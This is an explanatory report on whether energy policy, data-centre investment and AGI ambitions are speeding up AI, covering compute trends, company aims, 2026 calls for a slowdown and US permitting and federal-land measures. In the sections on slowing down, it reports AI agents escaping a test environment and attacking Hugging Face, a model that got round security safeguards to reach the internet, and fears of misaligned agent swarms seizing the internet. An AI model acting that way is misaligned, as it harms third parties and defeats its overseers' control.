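# Whether governments and companies are accelerating AI development through energy policy, data centres and investment in AGI

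## What accelerating AI would mean and how it could be shown

Accelerating the development of artificial intelligence (AI) means making its capabilities arrive earlier than they otherwise would have. Governments are changing energy and planning rules to suit data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on those buildings and the chips inside them, and several say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. These efforts may be making AI arrive sooner, but showing this takes several steps, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

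### From electricity to a finished model

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model handles its training examples well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and every answer the model later gives takes some more. Compute is the industry's word for the amount of computation available for training, testing and running models. People also use it loosely for the hardware, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

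Compute requires chips and electricity. Power on this scale is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The nonprofit Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the AI chips sold by about the start of 2026 would draw over 10 GW, not counting the additional power used by servers and buildings. That is roughly twice what New York City uses, according to the news site The Decoder. Because chips differ a lot in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3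 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Nuclear energy is relevant because data centres need so much power. A small modular reactor (SMR) is a nuclear reactor, usually of up to 300 megawatts, designed to be built mostly in factories. A one-gigawatt data centre would need at least four of them.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which for data centres include land, buildings, servers and chips. Much of this spending comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, mostly rent their compute from firms like these, according to Epoch AI. So the company that announces an AI ambition is often not the one that pays to build the data centres.

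A developer has to divide its compute between training, research and customers. In the first stage of training, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Further training refines it for particular uses. Our World in Data reports that since 2010, training compute for notable models has multiplied by about 4.3 every year. The highest estimate is about 940 septillion calculations (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros), for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

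The final training run, which produces a named model, accounts for a fairly small part of AI developers' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it went to final training runs. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, AI-generated training data and unreleased models. If this pattern is general, an extra data centre may speed up AI mainly by letting researchers try more ideas, which is much harder to observe from outside than a bigger training run.

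The remaining job is inference, which means answering users' requests. It competes with research for the same chips, and the competition seems to be getting tighter. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But customers also bring in revenue, which companies use, along with investors' money, to buy more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this loop as a flywheel.

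Bengio and colleagues name three drivers of progress: compute, data and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same performance for less compute. Energy policy and data centre investment directly affect only compute. They can help with the other two indirectly, for instance when more chips allow more experiments and the experiments lead to a better method.

### AGI, superintelligence and the AI of December 2026

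The AGI that companies say they are pursuing is less clearly defined than the equipment they are buying to build it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper in which Mark Gubrud wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. It is now used for various kinds of highly capable AI, and there is no agreed test for it.

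Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same tasks, covering ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, to see where each system falls in the human range. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Both could be called AGI in ordinary speech, though they might arrive years apart. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Superintelligence, a further step, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

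OpenAI and other developers have released newer models since GPT-5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. These scores mean little to an outsider, but the newsletter also reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human input, for about $1,000 each.

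According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a quarter of mathematics preprints from August 2026 acknowledge using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credit it with a substantial contribution to the research. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents (programs that write and run software largely unaided), and the value of these agents has recently been doubling about every month. If governments and companies are accelerating AI, they are accelerating a technology that already does research, including research on AI itself.

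### Intent, inputs and effect

The claim that governments and companies are accelerating AI can mean three things: that they want AI to come faster (intent), that they are adding money, power and chips faster than before (inputs), or that capabilities arrive earlier than they otherwise would have (effect). Only the third is acceleration in the proper sense, and only the third requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the policy or investment.

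A policy intended to accelerate AI can fail to do so even when it is carried out. Suppose a data centre needs a permit, which takes 24 months, and electrical transformers, which take 36, and the builder can pursue both at once. If a government halves the permit time to 12 months to speed up AI development, the data centre still opens in month 36, because the transformers still take that long. If the permit instead took 36 months and the transformers 24, halving the permit time would open the site a year earlier. Someone reading the rule could not tell which case applied without also knowing which step was delaying the builder.

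A policy sincerely meant to accelerate AI can fail to do so in other ways. A tax break may only move a data centre from one state to another, without making it larger or getting it built sooner. Or the new chips may be used to recommend videos. Policies with other aims can also accelerate AI, as when a grid reform that legislators passed to help factories lets an AI company connect sooner.

### Why fast growth is not acceleration

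Suppose that some AI capability becomes possible once developers have 800 units of compute, and that they start with 100.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Reaches 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy: compute doubles every year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | after 3 years |
| A policy adds 100 units at the start; compute still doubles every year | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | after 2 years |
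| A policy raises growth to threefold a year | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | after about 1.9 years |

With no policy, compute doubles every twelve months and so grows eightfold in three years. The growth rate stays constant and nothing arrives early, although a chart would look explosive because each year's addition is twice the last. The one-off addition brings the capability forward by a full year without changing the growth rate. Someone who saw only the second row might wrongly conclude that the policy had done nothing, because compute still doubles every year.

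Much public argument about acceleration is about whether the growth rate is rising, which is a useful but separate question. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses the word this way in scenarios it drew up with Bengio and colleagues. They compare "progress continues" to Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. Their example of "progress accelerates" is DNA sequencing, where the rate of improvement itself rose between 2000 and 2020.

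On this measure the current record is mixed. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues put the figure for 2023 at roughly sixfold, so growth has slowed but is still very fast. Capabilities, however, have been improving faster than before. Scores on Epoch AI's index have climbed more steeply since developers introduced models that reason step by step in late 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, similarly reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

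Investment could still be accelerating AI even though growth in chip sales has slowed, because sales might have grown more slowly still without it. A rising growth rate can also mislead. Todd notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's rising share of the total would raise the combined growth rate even if neither company sped up.

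### What each kind of evidence can establish

Public statements are evidence of intent, and fairly good evidence when they are specific and the speaker has something to lose by making them. But a company may sound ambitious to attract investors, and a minister may want to appear active. Legal texts are stronger evidence because they establish what a government has ordered, allowed or paid for, and from what date. Other records are needed to show whether an agency carried out the order or any builder made use of it.

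Company accounts, which are usually audited, show how much money was spent. They are a less precise guide to compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the hyperscalers' AI capex goes to data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Satellite images, chip shipments and reactor records are better evidence of what has been built, but they don't show what the machines are doing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a new data centre may well contribute nothing to frontier research. Chip counts can also understate what a site can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

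Votes and surveys show what people want, and a binding vote also shows what a particular place will permit. A town that rejects a data centre stops it from being built there, but the decision may delay AI development slightly or just move the data centre to a neighbouring county.

To measure a policy's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They can make this estimate with economic and statistical models, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about what limits progress. Experiments are better where they are possible. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran one on the much smaller question of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. It randomly allowed the tools on some tasks and forbade them on others. The programmers believed that AI was making them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it.

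When METR (2026) repeated the study with newer tools, the method worked less well. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thinks developers probably gain more speed from AI than before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. If it is this hard to estimate how long one programmer would have taken on one task without AI, it will be harder to estimate what would have happened without a national energy policy, which nobody can assign at random.

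METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct measurement of acceleration at a leading developer. After eleven weeks with access to internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

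METR also tried to identify what caused the change, which a trend line cannot show. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Data centres could still be part of the explanation, because the AI that helps Anthropic's researchers also runs on chips, and METR's figure does not separate the effect of better models from the effect of having enough compute to run them.

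## What AI companies say they are trying to build

Several of the largest AI developers say publicly that they want to build AGI or superintelligence. They mean different things by these words, and most of their mission statements include a goal but not how quickly the company wants to reach it.

### The stated aims

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a looser definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and described the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve gradually, because a long wait would let spare computing power build up and make a sudden jump in capability more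 likely.

Three months later Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote about what might come after AGI in *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, the podcaster Dwarkesh says Amodei believes this is just a few years away. A passage from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Lockwood's notes, suggests that AI may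 be only one or two years from building its own successors.

Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its researchers were more exact in a 2025 paper on AGI safety, where they described a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Elon Musk's xAI, which became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, says it wants to understand the universe. Musk has described AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, which is a much higher bar than doing most paid work.

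Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba prefer to talk about superintelligence, and they define it loosely. Meta created its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. A month later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta would give everyone their own to use for their own goals. Mustafa Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team in November 2025. He called its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays in the service of people, and rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty but only a beginning, and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence.

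Some of these definitions are vague, but the statements are decent evidence that the companies want to build AI far more advanced than today's. They are weaker evidence that the companies want it as soon as possible, and Suleyman's statements are some evidence against that.

### What shareholders hear

The companies that pay for most of the data centres give their investors a more ordinary reason for building them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted mentions of superintelligence on large technology companies' earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026 and found none on Amazon's or Google's.

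Amazon's executives said that customers who spend money on AI also buy more of the company's older cloud services, such as storage and networking. They expected the cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Google's executives said that most of their capital spending went on equipment to support the company's investments in AI, and mentioned the cost of stocking up on AI chips to sell. Even at Meta, where Zuckerberg has promised superintelligence to everyone, executives spent part of the call discussing when Muse, the company's AI, would pay for itself. They said Muse was very expensive to run but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

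The absence of one word from one quarter's calls is weak evidence of a company's goals, and Google owns a laboratory that has pursued AGI since 2010. Amazon's argument is more informative than the count because it would justify new data centres even if AGI never arrived, as long as customers kept renting the computers. A good part of the current building would therefore probably go ahead without any AGI ambition. Amazon could also accelerate AI without particularly intending to, since the developers that do talk about AGI rent much of their compute from companies like Amazon.

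Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company said it based this judgement more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on anything its current models had done. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the filing came weeks before Amodei asked Congress to make the whole industry slow down.

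### A goal, a sales pitch or both

Sceptics think talk of AGI is mainly a way to attract money and talented staff, and to influence regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that the pursuit of money shapes new technologies, whatever their inventors believe. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing its share sale, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, while Amodei was warning about the dangers of racing. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) covers a similar complaint about OpenAI, which had published policy ideas for a world with superintelligence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the document a real improvement on earlier ones, but pointed out that OpenAI's executives were leading lobbying efforts through Leading the Future, a political fund that backs policies friendly to the AI industry.

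There is good evidence that the companies are sincere about trying to build AGI. OpenAI wrote its charter four years before ChatGPT, when it had little to sell, and DeepMind's founders were talking about AGI in 2010, when doing so was more likely to put investors off. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed work to their own disadvantage.

I wouldn't treat the two readings as rivals, and the $30 trillion figure shows why.

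That is around a quarter of everything the world produces in a year, and a company could only hope to sell on that scale if AI did a large share of all paid work. Anthropic is therefore pitching something close to AGI. Executives' sincerity also matters less for the pace of AI than it might seem, because companies can spend the money they raise on chips whether or not they believe their own slogans.

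### Calls to slow down

In 2026 many of the same people began asking for slower progress. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

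On July 28, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signers that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signers included Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said it expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

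By September the language was more urgent. Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, reports that Pachocki argued in a September 6 essay that alignment and monitoring methods were still too weak for developers to go on scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Six days later, Amodei (2026) stated flatly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

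Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, about as misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

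He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk responded favourably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the call as gaining traction.

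Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines a possible US law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pace frontier development more generally. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that, under the proposed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

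A company that needed six months to build each generation of models, using the previous one to help, would produce six generations in three years. If a 90-day wait added three months to every cycle, the company would produce four. The real effect would probably be smaller, because its researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal later the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes its two principles. Under the first, AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, which they could relax as safety methods and human abilities improved. Under the second, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

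They suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the probability rises to one in two. OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Neither man wanted to stop building AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Both companies want to reach much the same goal, but more slowly.

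### Objections to the proposals

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a fair description of its present effect, since companies cannot be held to a limit that has no number. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards would matter more if someone outside the companies had the power to judge those safeguards.

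Perplexity could also be a poor measure of progress, because developers can improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and researchers reward success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to a perplexity limit could therefore use its chips for reinforcement learning instead and keep improving its models.

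Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company is seeking rules that will protect it from competitors. The charge has some force, because a large company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a new one can, and a slowdown might help whichever company is ahead. But Amodei also holds some positions that a company seeking protection from competitors would normally oppose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits.

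Mowshowitz's own objection is that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers makes others copy them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Amodei believes the safety benefits justify this acceleration, but Mowshowitz disagrees because he thinks even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate.

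### Whether any company has slowed on its own

Altman has said that AI is progressing too fast. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) responded sarcastically that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken steps to slow down, but so far the delays amount to weeks.

OpenAI acted first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on August 8 that the company had paused some internal work on its Astra model, which had proved much better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published ten days later, cited both Astra's cybersecurity ability and the Hugging Face attack. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026) adds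 that the company had stopped reinforcement training of Astra models for two weeks and put later training plans on hold. But OpenAI had launched Astra by the time Pachocki's essay appeared on September 6.

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause to an internal model that got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

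Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and the company wants time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may extend it, but it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to impose.

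These sacrifices are evidence against the view that the companies' warnings are only marketing, but they are weaker evidence that AI will arrive later. A delayed training run frees chips for other experiments, so a six-week delay may set research back by less than six weeks. The slowdown also hasn't reached the companies that build the data centres. In October, Amazon and Google both told investors that they would spend more in 2027. The day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models.

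### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

Amodei wrote that six weeks is a very substantial delay when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, it would lose half its lead by delaying six weeks. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The table ranks the outcomes for one company, with 4 as the best.

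| | Its rival slows | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows | 3: both have time for safety work | 1: it falls behind |
| The company races | 4: it takes the lead | 2: both take more risk |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get their second-worst outcome, although both would have preferred to slow down together.

This argument depends on a company preferring to race even when its rival has slowed. But if its leaders are frightened enough of losing control of AI, they may prefer a joint slowdown to winning. Each company would then willingly slow down if it could be sure the other was doing the same, and the main difficulty would be checking. Amodei makes roughly this case for embedded evaluators, who would have the access to verify that a company was keeping its commitments.

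Companies may also have trouble agreeing on a slowdown even if they all want one. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, though a consensus might be hard to reach. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) sum up the resulting position in their headline, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

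Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which limits how far he would slow down without an agreement that includes China. Altman and colleagues argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence might take something like a global surveillance regime, because building it costs less every year and more groups are trying. That argument is stronger for abilities AI already has than for new ones. Copying last year's model gets cheaper, but the most advanced models still require so much compute that only a handful of companies can afford to train them, and those companies would be much easier to monitor than the whole world.

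In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing, although both say that superintelligence may be near and that racing toward it is dangerous.

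## What governments have ordered, funded and exempted

Governments have mostly helped AI companies build data centres. The United States has offered developers permission, land, power, money and tax exemptions. The announcements tend to come well before the legal texts, and in December 2026 several of the largest measures still depended on a lease or a regulator's decision.

### Permission to build

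Joe Biden signed the first American order on AI infrastructure on January 14, 2025, in his last week as president. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) lists keeping adversaries from obtaining "powerful future systems" as one of its purposes. According to *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, agencies had to find federal land suitable for AI infrastructure and related clean energy, invite proposals and lease the land. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) said the programme would also speed up the shift to clean energy without imposing new costs on families.

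Donald Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, but kept its central idea of opening federal land to data centres. His administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the AI Race", the same day. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan contains over 90 near-term federal actions in three groups, the first of which is called "Accelerating AI innovation". Acceleration is therefore an explicit goal of the plan, but agencies have to carry out each action.

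The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which replaced Biden's order, covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. It also covers what they depend on, including transformers, gas turbines and chips. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if any of four cabinet secretaries designates it, which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

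Most of the order concerns environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the effects of their own major actions, which can include funding or approving someone else's project. Trump told agencies to look for categorical exclusions, which are types of action that normally do little harm and so need no detailed study, and to create new ones for data centres. He also narrowed what counts as a major action. If a federal loan covers less than half of a data centre's cost, the agency presumes that it lacks substantial control over the project, and the loan does not trigger a review. If the loan covers half or more, the agency has to judge how much control it has.

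The order also requires the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits by changing its rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws, and to find contaminated sites that developers could reuse. Wildlife officials must consider the usual kinds of construction over the next ten years in a single review, which could save them from starting again with every project. The Army must review whether data centres need their own standard permit for work in rivers and wetlands.

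These changes bind agencies, but the order states that it creates no legal rights for builders to enforce, and that agencies must follow existing law and stay within the money Congress provides. The order also does little for a company that builds on private land with private money and needs no federal permit, because the environmental review law already doesn't apply to such projects. Local governments usually decide whether they can be built. The order should matter more for pipelines and power lines, which often cross federal land or protected waters.

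### Federal land

The Energy Department owns large sites where the government once made material for nuclear weapons. Many of them already have power lines and water supplies, which makes them attractive to data centre developers. In 2025 the department listed 16 sites that it might open to technology companies, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

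The biggest project is at Portsmouth, Ohio. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a plan by SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, for a 10-gigawatt data centre and 10 gigawatts of new generation, nearly all of it gas-fired. The data centre's power capacity would roughly match Epoch AI's estimate of the power needed to run all the AI chips sold by about the start of 2026. Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under its trade agreement with the United States, and SB Energy is investing $4.2 billion in power lines with the local utility, AEP Ohio.

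The investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. NextEra Energy would build gas plants and batteries that would supply more power than the campus needs, with the surplus going to the regional grid.

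The department's nuclear security agency has also chosen a contractor for a project at Savannah River, South Carolina (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). In late November 2026, the Army offered 25-year leases on parts of nine bases. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the Army would prefer a power plant and a data centre together, would consider a power plant alone, and will reject any proposal for a data centre alone. The leased site must also be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and maintain it for at least 14 days. So the Army is using the demand for data centres partly to make its own electricity supply more secure.

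| Federal land | Planned data centre | Planned power | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | 10 GW, including 9.2 GW of gas | Partners chosen; construction due to begin in 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Partners chosen; state approval of the power agreement pending in July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Size not announced | 2 GW on site | Lease negotiations from July 2026 |
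| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None for now | None for now | Proposals turned down in 2026 |
| Nine Army bases | Open to proposals | Open to proposals | Bids close on January 18, 2027 |

In October 2025 the Energy Department asked for proposals for two parcels at Oak Ridge, and a senior official spoke of "Manhattan Project 2.0". *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, August 2026) reports that the department has turned down all the companies that replied, at least for now. A spokesman said it wanted to concentrate on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. The Portsmouth project had been public for five months by then, but its paperwork was apparently still unfinished.

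AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said the investment in Ohio would not have been possible without the partnership. But he benefits from the deal, and SoftBank might have built on private land elsewhere, perhaps later or on a smaller scale. If AGI arrives in a few years, as Amodei forecasts, most of Paducah's contribution will come after it, unless parts of the campus open well before 2031.

### Power from the grid

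A large data centre connects to a network that also serves other customers, so someone has to check whether the lines can carry the extra power and decide who pays if they can't. In much of the United States, regional grid operators do this, each under a tariff, a rulebook of prices and conditions that the federal energy regulator approves.

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write a national rule for connecting users of 20 megawatts or more to the grid. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, a law firm's analysis, lists some of Wright's principles: standard studies, easier connection for data centres built beside power plants, and large users paying the full cost of the upgrades they require. Many in the industry expected a single detailed rule.

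On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to explain within 60 days why their tariffs were still fair to large users, or else to propose changes. It asked them to address slow studies, unclear costs, data centres that share a site with a generator, and customers willing to use less power when the network is busy. The orders themselves did not change any tariffs, as Foley points out, although FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, spoke in the agency's news release of "transforming the way large energy users access the grid". They also do not apply in areas without one of these grid operators, and they leave retail electricity rates and the siting of power plants to the states.

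This caution has a legal basis. FERC had traditionally left the connection of electricity users, as opposed to power plants, to others, and it was unclear whether it had the authority to do what Wright proposed. FERC made its orders harder to challenge by confining them to transmission, which it clearly regulates. Sorg and Paullin (2026) judged in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of the administration's wishes but put the operators on a "short leash". Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that one commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. Wright's original proposal also remains open in case the regional approach fails.

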